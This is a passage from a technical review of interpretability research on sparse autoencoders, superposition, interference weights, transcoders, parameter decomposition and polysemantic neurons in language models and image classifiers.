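The restriction on the directions is also looser than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, so the restricted units can't point straight at most features, but training can still move them much closer. The encoder, which determines which text activates each unit, is also trained without this restriction. Fixing the encoder is the stricter test of readability, and in that test only about 30% of units had explanations that scored above 0.7.

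The editing result is harder to dismiss. To edit a fact such as the country Paris is in, the researchers train a mask that selects which units' activations to copy over from a city such as Tokyo. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. In layer 12, directions kept near their random start scored as well as fully trained ones. Successful edits are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features. With 73,728 units available, training the mask may produce a working combination for many different sets of directions.

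The other two layers tested are less informative about editing. An edit that does nothing leaves every other attribute unchanged, so it should score about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama 3 8B. One restricted SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing, but still scored 0.49. The baselines come close to the trained SAEs in these layers mainly because the trained SAEs barely edit anything.

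Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a judgment on SAEs. They recommend training the same baselines alongside any new type of SAE and measuring the gap between them on each evaluation separately.

### Board games with a known state

Researchers can use board games to test for features that the model has to compute. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. The transformers had learned to predict the next move from lists of moves and were never given the board. The chess model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and earlier work had shown that a linear classifier could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

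The researchers could therefore write down in advance what a good SAE might find. For chess, one set of properties covered each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, or 768 in all. Another set covered strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned. They used two measures:

1. **Coverage.** For each property, find the unit that detects it best and record its F1 score, which is high only if the unit fires on most cases of the property and on little else. Then average over the properties.
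2. **Board reconstruction.** Use one set of 1,000 games to find units that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a piece on a square. Then use only those units to reconstruct the boards in another 1,000 games.

Many units responded only to surface details of the move list, but others detected a knight on f3 or a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Heap and colleagues report that this work also found that SAEs recovered much more of this structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

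This is a good reply to the random-transformer results, at least for these models. A knight's position depends on a series of moves, so a feature for a single token can't capture it. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because concepts in language tend to be sparse already, whereas useful chess concepts may not be.

Knowing the state of the board still doesn't tell us which features the model uses. The model might represent common arrangements of several pieces instead of single pieces, and a unit that responds to such an arrangement would score poorly on coverage. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both measures depend on which properties they thought to include.

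### How many known features do SAEs recover?

Synthetic activations remove this uncertainty because the experimenter chooses the true directions. The original toy test had two features per dimension and about five active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues made the problem much harder, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of total units and active units.

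When all the features were equally frequent, three of the four types of SAE failed almost completely. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

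With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference on each feature is about √(20/100), or 0.45 times the signal, which makes the test hard. TopK succeeded, so the task was possible, at least with equal frequencies. However, its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where the restricted versions of TopK again performed close to the trained one. The synthetic data also contained no noise, so the true features would have explained 100% of the variance. Nobody knows the ceiling for a language model, so it is hard to tell whether 71% or 85% is good.

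*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, where a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Some features are correlated, and features vary widely in how often they are active. The SAEs have only 4,096 units, because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer units than the models have features.

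The researchers treated each unit as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The best type, the nested (Matryoshka) SAE, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Allowing more active units made the SAEs miss fewer cases but produce more false positives. Every feature here was built as a direction, so nonlinear features can't explain these errors. Some of the errors may be due to hedging, since the SAEs had so few units.

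SAEs that reconstructed better did not reliably recover the true features better. Nested SAEs matched the true features best but explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick units one at a time to explain what the earlier units left over, explained the most variance but matched the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well, because their iterative search fitted accidental overlaps between directions. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' worry that an iterative search might be too strong.

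The relation between variance explained and recovery of the true directions seems to depend on which SAEs are compared. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same synthetic features with 20 active units, and the types that explained more variance also recovered the true directions better. Nested SAEs came last on both. The two studies used different settings and measures of recovery, so they don't show which type is best. Variance explained may be a fair guide among similar SAEs, but it is risky for comparing designs that search for active units in different ways.

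### Do the usual benchmarks track recovery?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same synthetic features to check the evaluations in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He trained 35 SAEs and compared their scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones.

Detecting concepts with a few units worked fairly well as a test of SAEs. For single features that the SAE had room to learn, the test's rank correlation with recovery was 0.70 using one unit and 0.76 using four. With 16 units, the test could no longer distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. Almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

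Two other tests did badly. One trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data where every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the units most associated with gender. At its standard setting, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. When the test ablated 500 units, SAEs with better directions tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). The other test checks whether ablating the units for one class damages only the classifier for that class. Its standard score was almost uncorrelated with recovery. On Gemma, with 500 units ablated, both tests' scores fell as the SAE trained, as if training made it worse.

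Noise also affects the comparison with partly random SAEs. Chanin estimates that two single-run scores on the five-dataset version of single-unit detection must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between the fully trained SAE and their best baseline. They averaged three seeds, which reduces the noise, but a small gap on this test is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. A newer version with 113 datasets can reliably separate scores that differ by only about 0.004, so it would be a better test of the same baselines.

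Chanin could not check the scores for written explanations or the fact-editing test in this way, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words and there is no language model to edit. These are two of the evaluations on which the partly random SAEs came closest to the trained ones.

### From readable to explained

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from claims that it is present in the activations to claims that it explains the network's computation. For example, a unit that fires when there is a knight on f3 is evidence that this information is present in the activations, but its firing alone doesn't explain the network's computation.

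The weakest claim is that the activations contain a piece of information, such as the knight's position. A classifier that can predict the position from the activations is enough to show this, but the model may not use all the information a classifier can extract. Even the activations of a transformer with random weights contain the identity of the current token.

A stronger claim is that "knight on f3" is a good description of when the unit fires. Supporting this claim requires showing that the description predicts the unit's activations, both weak and strong, on new games. The claim can be true even if the unit has no effect on the model's predictions.

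Showing that the model uses the information requires changing it. If removing the unit's direction stopped the model from predicting moves by that knight but left its other predictions unchanged, the model would probably be relying on that direction. The ablations of the Arabic feature are evidence of this kind. The fact-editing results show why such tests need a baseline with random or partly random directions. If those directions work equally well, the experiment has found information that the model uses, but not how the model divides it into features.

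Explaining the computation requires more than these scores measure. We would have to show how the model computes from the list of moves that the knight is on f3, and how it then uses this to choose a legal move. In the one-layer transformer, the logit weights nearly explain how the Arabic feature affects the model's output, but they don't explain how the attention and MLP weights detect Arabic text.

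## Can computation with overlapping features be read from the weights?

Researchers have so far read computation with overlapping features from the weights only in very small networks. They have traced how a few toy networks do it, and one family of methods can split the weights of the toy model of superposition into one part per feature. In a language model, overlap also creates useless connections between features, and there is no easy way to separate these from the useful ones.

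### Absolute values with too few neurons

The earlier toy models only store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature. Feature values now range from −1 to 1, and the network has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons are enough to compute one absolute value exactly, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

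If x is −0.6, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

The researchers then trained a network with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 absolute values at two neurons each. When the features were often active, each neuron served a single feature. When the features were sparse enough, neurons served several at once, and the network represented more features than it had neurons. It may not have computed all 100 well. Each feature mattered 20% less than the one before, so the first 20 carried about 99% of the total importance.

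At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few more. These neurons look monosemantic at their strongest activations and polysemantic at weaker ones, like many neurons in language models.

### A neuron shared unequally

Elhage and colleagues analyzed the weights of one network in which features shared only a few neurons. Suppose a neuron handles the positive side of feature a and the negative side of feature b. With equal weights, it would compute ReLU(a − b) and add the result to both outputs. If a is 1 and b is 0, both outputs would be 1, although the output for b should be 0.

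The trained network used unequal weights instead. The shared neuron computes

ReLU(2a − b/2)

and has an output weight of 1/2 for a and 2 for b. Each feature still has the right effect on its own output, since 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 × 2 = 1. But a now causes a false signal of 2 × 2 = 4 on the output for b, while b causes one of only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on the output for a.

A second neuron cancels the large false signal. It fires when a is positive and strongly inhibits the output for b. For example, if the neuron computes ReLU(a) and has an output weight of −5 for b, that output becomes 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0.

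| Input | Correct outputs (a, b) | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 0 |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 1 |

The unequal weights concentrate most of the interference in one direction, where a single inhibiting neuron can remove it. The arrangement gives an error when both features are active, which is rare for sparse features. With a = 1 and b = −1, the output for b is 2 × 2.5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1. The arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also does other work, because otherwise a neuron that computes ReLU(a) could handle the positive side of a by itself.

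### How many functions can a layer compute?

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that shares neurons much more widely. Its features are either on (1) or off (0), and the task is to compute the AND of every pair, meaning whether both are on. One neuron can compute this for one pair as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but a thousand features would need 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own.

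The shared design connects each neuron to a random set of features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two of its features are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features A and B shows whether both are on. If they are, all of these neurons fire. If only A is on, a neuron in this group fires only if it is also connected to another active feature, which is unlikely when few features are active. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the width needs to grow only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features.

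This result is striking for extremely large numbers of features, but not for realistic ones. Shi and colleagues calculate that the eighth power of the logarithm is about 25 billion for a million features. The formula also divides by the square of the permitted error, so for an error of 0.1 the proof requires 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constants, which is five times the number of pairs of features. The layer may work with far fewer neurons, but the proof doesn't show this.

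If the inputs are in superposition, the required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Small errors can then build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with layers that reduce the errors in the features' values. They cite weak evidence that GPT-2 does something similar, since small changes to its activations often have little effect on the output.

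"Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition" proves that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of input features. So if a linear classifier can detect text that is both French and legal from a model's activations, that is poor evidence that the model uses this combination. Similarly, SAEs can find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, so finding such a feature in a trained model is poor evidence that the model uses it.

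Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far neuron sharing can go. Suppose a single network design must be able to compute any list of N ANDs, in any order, depending on how its weights are set. Each list needs different weights. There are N! ways to order the outputs, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!) bits, or about N log₂ N. A network with a fixed number of layers of n neurons has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least of order

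√(N log N)

For a million outputs, the limit is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constants. Storing a million features, with a fixed number active at once, takes far less width, of order log N, or about 20. Adler and Shavit extend the limit to networks that make some errors, and they design a network that comes close to it.

The all-pairs layer doesn't violate this limit, because it performs one fixed computation. The limit applies to a design that could be trained for any of a huge number of tasks, and a network specialized for one task can be smaller. Even so, the result suggests that the number of weights in a layer is a better guide to how much it can compute than the number of features it stores.

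### Does training find such solutions?

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and none of the others. They called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

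Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation for the low loss. The network stores its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. If E is the embedding matrix, the residual connection delivers EᵀEx instead of x. To produce the right output, the neurons must therefore supply

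ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The network can reduce its loss by correcting the leakage, Mx, without computing more than 50 ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's advantage over the simple baseline disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with leakage and then continued training it without leakage. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point. They could not fully explain the trained solution. Weights they constructed from M beat the baseline but not the trained network.

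In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection. With squared error as the loss, the network still computed only half of the 100 functions. When they changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, it computed all of them about equally well.

Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes large ones more than squaring does. Suppose a network can have either no error on half the features and an error of 0.4 on the rest, or an error of 0.3 on all of them. The average squared error is lower for the first option (0.08 against 0.09), but the average fourth power is lower for the second (0.0081 against 0.0128).

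The new solution resembles the random sets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. To test this account, the researchers moved the activations that one feature produces to another feature's neurons. In every case, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature. They also replaced all the weights with a version that keeps the sets but has only three adjustable numbers. The resulting network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that ignores half the features.

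This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the result depends heavily on the loss. Unlike the compressed-computation network, the absolute-value network shared neurons under squared error. This may be because it has a final ReLU, which removes negative interference, and the compressed-computation network doesn't. Language models are trained on neither of these losses, so the experiments don't show how common computation in superposition is in them.

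### Interference weights

Even if researchers knew all of a language model's features, they would still have to work out which ones affect which. Suppose a matrix W connects two layers, feature i has direction dᵢ in the first, and feature j has reading direction rⱼ in the second. The connection between them, called a virtual weight, is

rⱼ · (Wdᵢ)

Overlap distorts these numbers. Suppose feature B has a useful connection of strength 5 to some output, and feature A's direction includes 0.2 of B's. This overlap gives A a connection of strength 1 to the same output, even if A is unrelated to that output. Connections that exist only because directions overlap are called interference weights.

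Interference weights would explain why the Arabic feature and its match in a second one-layer transformer had strongly correlated activations (0.91) but weakly correlated logit weights (0.23).

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reproduced this pattern with known features. The output of the storage-only toy model is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so WᵀW contains the virtual weight from every input feature to every output. Ideally, the weights between different features would be zero, so that each output depended only on its own feature. In the pentagon arrangement, however, these weights are the overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81, which cause interference.

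Olah and colleagues trained two such networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Most weights were near zero and the useful ones were separate from the rest, much like the logit weights of the Hebrew feature in the one-layer transformer. They stopped the training early because this matched the transformer better. With full training, the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks.

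In this example, one could discard the small weights. That wouldn't work for the transformer's base64 feature, because some of its interference weights are as large as some of its useful ones. Olah and colleagues produced the same overlap in size with a harder toy task, in which the network had to imitate a layer with random connections between features.

Olah and colleagues offer two ways to define an interference weight. One compares each weight with its value in an ideal network where features don't have to overlap. The other removes each weight and checks whether the loss gets worse. Both require a huge amount of computation at scale, since 10 million features in each of two layers have 100 trillion possible connections. Rules that need less computation keep the weights that are largest, have the largest average effect, or matter most often. These rules looked more promising when the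 researchers judged them by how much they improved the loss than by how many useful weights they found.

The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to have low confidence in all of its claims. They also aren't sure that safety researchers can ignore interference weights, which change the model's outputs. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail.

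### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs describe activations but not how an MLP transforms them. The effect of an SAE feature on the next layer depends on which neurons the other active features have switched on, so it changes from input to input. A transcoder is a sparse network that replaces the MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few learned directions. As Shi and colleagues explain, the direct effect of one transcoder unit on a later one is

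(activation of the first unit) × (its output direction · the later unit's input weights)

The second factor is the same for every input, so it can be read from the transcoder's weights. But it is also a virtual weight, so it can still include interference, and it describes the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models in tests by their developers. They did worse than SAEs on six layers of Gemma 2 2B in tests by the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

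An attribution graph applies the formula to a single prompt. Its nodes include the units active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each unit contributes to later ones. An inactive unit contributes nothing, whatever its weights. If 100 of 10 million units are active in each of two layers, only 10,000 of the 100 trillion possible connections matter. Olah and colleagues say they studied these graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

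A graph explains only one prompt, and the same feature may work differently on others. Graphs based on transcoders also keep the model's attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Error nodes carry whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, so the graph always gives the model's exact output, even when the transcoders are poor. The size of these nodes is therefore an important measure of how much the graph leaves unexplained.

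A similar approach looks for the SAE features behind a task instead of a single prompt. Shi and colleagues describe a study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M in which about 100 features explained most of the behavior, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But removing the SAEs' errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the features didn't give a complete account.

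### What a feature reads and writes

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret SAE features from the weights, without using any text. Multiplying a feature's encoder weights by the token embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate it. Its logit weights, which Bricken and colleagues also used, show which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng also measure how the feature changes what the next attention layer searches for and what it finds.

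A feature counted as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Judged by the tokens they promote, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. The trend in Llama reversed when features were judged by the tokens that activate them, which suggests that its early features mostly detect input tokens and its late ones mostly predict output tokens.

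Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each measure at the median of one layer. The shares depend on these cutoffs, but the trends across layers held when they varied the cutoffs. They also ablated features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, ablating a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than ablating a non-semantic feature of similar size changed the logit of that feature's top token.

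The approach recovers a feature's clearest direct effects, which are the least likely to be interference. It doesn't sort the many weaker weights into useful and accidental ones. A feature that works mainly through several later layers may also show no clear pattern.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components instead of splitting its activations into features. Braun and colleagues look for components that meet three conditions:

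- They add up to the original weights.
- Only a few are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, involving few directions and few layers.

The first test of the method was on the toy model of superposition. The network needs column i of W, the direction of feature i, only when that feature is active. The natural components are therefore copies of W with every column but one set to zero. Five features in two dimensions should give five components, but standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition can find at most two, because W has only two rows.

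The method recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity to the true columns of 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in 10. The recovered columns were too short, at 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively. The method required a special adjustment for the smaller network.

These components also separate useful weights from interference in this model. If Zᵢ is the component that contains only column i, then ZᵢᵀZᵢ has a single nonzero entry, which is the useful weight from feature i to its own output. The interference weight between features i and j appears only in ZᵢᵀZⱼ, which combines two components. So when only feature i is active, keeping only Zᵢ removes all the interference. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this kind of separation against known interference in a more complicated network.

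The original method requires a lot of computation, since every component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller components, each of which reads one direction and writes another within a single weight matrix. For every input, a small network predicts each component's importance, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A component with an importance of 0 must therefore be safe to remove wholly or partly. A penalty on importance pushes as many of these values as possible toward 0.

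This version recovered the known components of the superposition toy model without the shrinkage. It also worked on a variant with an extra matrix in the hidden layer, where the first method had performed poorly.

Both methods also found a component for each of the 100 functions in the compressed-computation model. That result is now harder to interpret, because the model probably doesn't compute 100 functions the way its designers assumed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their new network as a better test.

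In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the decomposition to withstand the most damaging removals of unimportant components they could find, rather than random removals. Many of the resulting components were interpretable. In one attention layer, for example, two components work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Components often spread over several attention heads, which researchers usually study separately. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also edited components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

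The decomposition seems to split features less than transcoders do. The number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, while the number of active transcoder units grew with the size of the transcoder. But the components don't fully meet the method's own standard, because a 320-step search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

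More fundamentally, Olah and colleagues doubt that the weights of a network in superposition are always a sum of separate parts. Suppose a network has to double two features that it stores in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. A larger network with a dimension for each feature would have two weights of 2, which add up to 4 rather than 2. One could call the shared weight a single component for both features, but this is less natural when two features' directions overlap only partly, because the features then share some of a weight but need different values for it.

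## Does superposition explain why neurons respond to unrelated things?

Superposition probably explains some polysemantic neurons, but fewer than many researchers assumed after the toy models appeared. Those models showed that superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but not that it is the usual cause in real models. The loss function, chance and ordinary generalization can have the same effect, and work from late 2026 suggests that many neurons are less polysemantic than they look.

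### Evidence from real neurons

Some of the most direct evidence comes from sparse probing, in which a classifier is trained to detect a chosen property from only a few neurons. In 2023, researchers probed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Some middle-layer neurons each seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text. In the early layers, no single neuron detected phrases such as "social security", because each relevant neuron also fired on many unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of a few such neurons identified the phrase almost perfectly.

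A successful probe for a phrase doesn't show that the model treats the phrase as a feature, even though the result looks like superposition because there are far more common phrases than neurons. "Social security", for example, is close to an AND of "social" and "security", and Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover such an AND even from a layer with random weights, if the layer is wide enough.

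Another piece of evidence is that many neurons in language models, like those in the absolute-value networks, look monosemantic only at their strongest activations. Superposition would explain this pattern, but it would also appear if each of these neurons responded strongly to typical cases of one concept and weakly to loosely related ones.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Rotating perpendicular features away from the neuron axes is enough to make neurons polysemantic, as the earlier two-neuron example showed. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds two other possibilities: the network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may encode inputs by composition, without a separate feature for each.

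Bricken and colleagues give an example in which the loss function favors a polysemantic neuron. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and the model has to predict which. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The cross-entropy loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct feature.

If the neuron fires only on A, one possibility remains when it is on and three remain when it is off. It is off three-quarters of the time, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two possibilities always remain, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron does better because it is on half the time, so it carries one bit of information, compared with 0.81 bits for the monosemantic one. No decoder could tell A from B, so this isn't superposition.

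The result depends on the loss. With squared error on the predicted probabilities, the two options tie at exactly 0.5. Adding a second neuron, on the other hand, makes cross-entropy favor polysemantic neurons even more strongly:

| Neurons | What they fire on | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | A | 0.82 |
| One | A or B | 0.69 |
| Two | A; B | 0.35 |
| Two | A or B; A or C | 0 |

In the last row, the two neurons encode the four inputs in binary. Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition of a feature. If the features are A, B, C and D, the layer stores four features in two dimensions. If they are "A or B" and "A or C", each neuron represents exactly one feature.

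Chance can make neurons polysemantic even when a layer has more neurons than features. Victor Lecomte and colleagues called this incidental polysemanticity in 2023. They studied small autoencoders in which only one feature is active at a time and training penalizes the sum of the absolute activations. Each feature starts with small random weights on every neuron. The penalty is lowest when a feature is concentrated on one neuron, and training usually concentrates it on the neuron where its initial weight was largest.

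Two features sometimes end up on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and training pushes them apart. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing separates them. With n features and m neurons, any two features land on the same neuron with a probability of about 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. The expected number of shared pairs is therefore about

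n(n − 1)/(4m)

For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs is about 250. It falls to about 25 with 10,000 neurons and to one with about 250,000. So polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

### Attempts to train clean neurons

Researchers at Anthropic first tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing how models are built and trained. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, which is the neuron's share when all the values are converted into probabilities. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so it weakens features that are spread over several neurons.

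More neurons became interpretable, but a normalization step after the SoLU may have undone part of the effect. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* describes the suspicion that such models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present. When none are present, normalization scales the suppressed activations back up, so the other features can still affect the output. A researcher who looked only at the interpretable neurons would miss the other features.

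In 2022, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger found that toy models could reach the same loss yet differ greatly in how monosemantic they were. The more monosemantic models had moderately negative biases, and the researchers used this to steer training toward such models. Giving the models more neurons also made them more monosemantic.

Training a language model may favor polysemantic neurons. In the four-feature example, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons tied on squared error, but the polysemantic neuron did better on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues still got polysemantic neurons when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. They concluded that preventing superposition would not be enough to make neurons monosemantic, and gave up the approach.

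In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights rather than the activations. They trained transformers on Python code with almost all weights set to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss. In the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones.

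The work shows that training can produce neurons with roles clear enough for people to trace a whole computation. But some neurons were still polysemantic, especially on harder tasks, and the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

### Were the original examples misread?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the best-known examples of superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and that most neurons in modern language models are readable.

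Olah and colleagues had looked for a shape shared by the cat faces and car fronts that excite one neuron, and found none. According to a summary of the essay in Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats excite it, while round objects such as wheels have the opposite effect. The earlier method for generating images had misled the researchers. It searches for the image that excites a neuron most, and it tended to add whiskers and fur because the training data contained so many animals. The new method keeps the generated image close to the path of activations that real images produce.

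If the neuron detects V shapes, it should also fire on them in images with neither cats nor cars, and its responses to flames and water jets fit this prediction. But people can find a rough V in many pictures, so a stronger test would measure how often the neuron fires on V shapes in new images chosen without looking at its activations.

The other example matters more for superposition. *Zoom In* described a car detector whose signal spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. Leiphone reports that, in the new analysis, these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars or dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination as a hidden car feature. If that is correct, it removes the main reason for calling the circuit superposition. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind, but this is weaker evidence because most of the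 field had moved from studying neurons to studying learned features.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version's last layer were easily interpretable, with the same model size and training data. Versions of the new model over a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

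In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. According to Leiphone, all 10 were interpretable. One "curves and rings" neuron replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that a crowded layer will always mix unrelated features. But the toy models predict superposition mainly for rare features, and curves are common in images. The toy models also merged correlated features when they had too little room, much as happened here.

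Earlier work on the same classifier gives some support to the older view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and found that at least some previously uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features. Cammarata disputes how clean such features are. According to Leiphone, learned features in the essay's tests responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

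### Most neuron poles have one main job

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a pole, and Cammarata's estimates for language models count poles rather than neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

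Those figures are far higher than earlier ones. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, and the median neuron studied by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14. But the models, tools and unit counted have all changed. A neuron with an unrelated job at each pole now counts as two clean poles, although it would traditionally count as polysemantic. If the poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and for some of those neurons the two jobs would be different.

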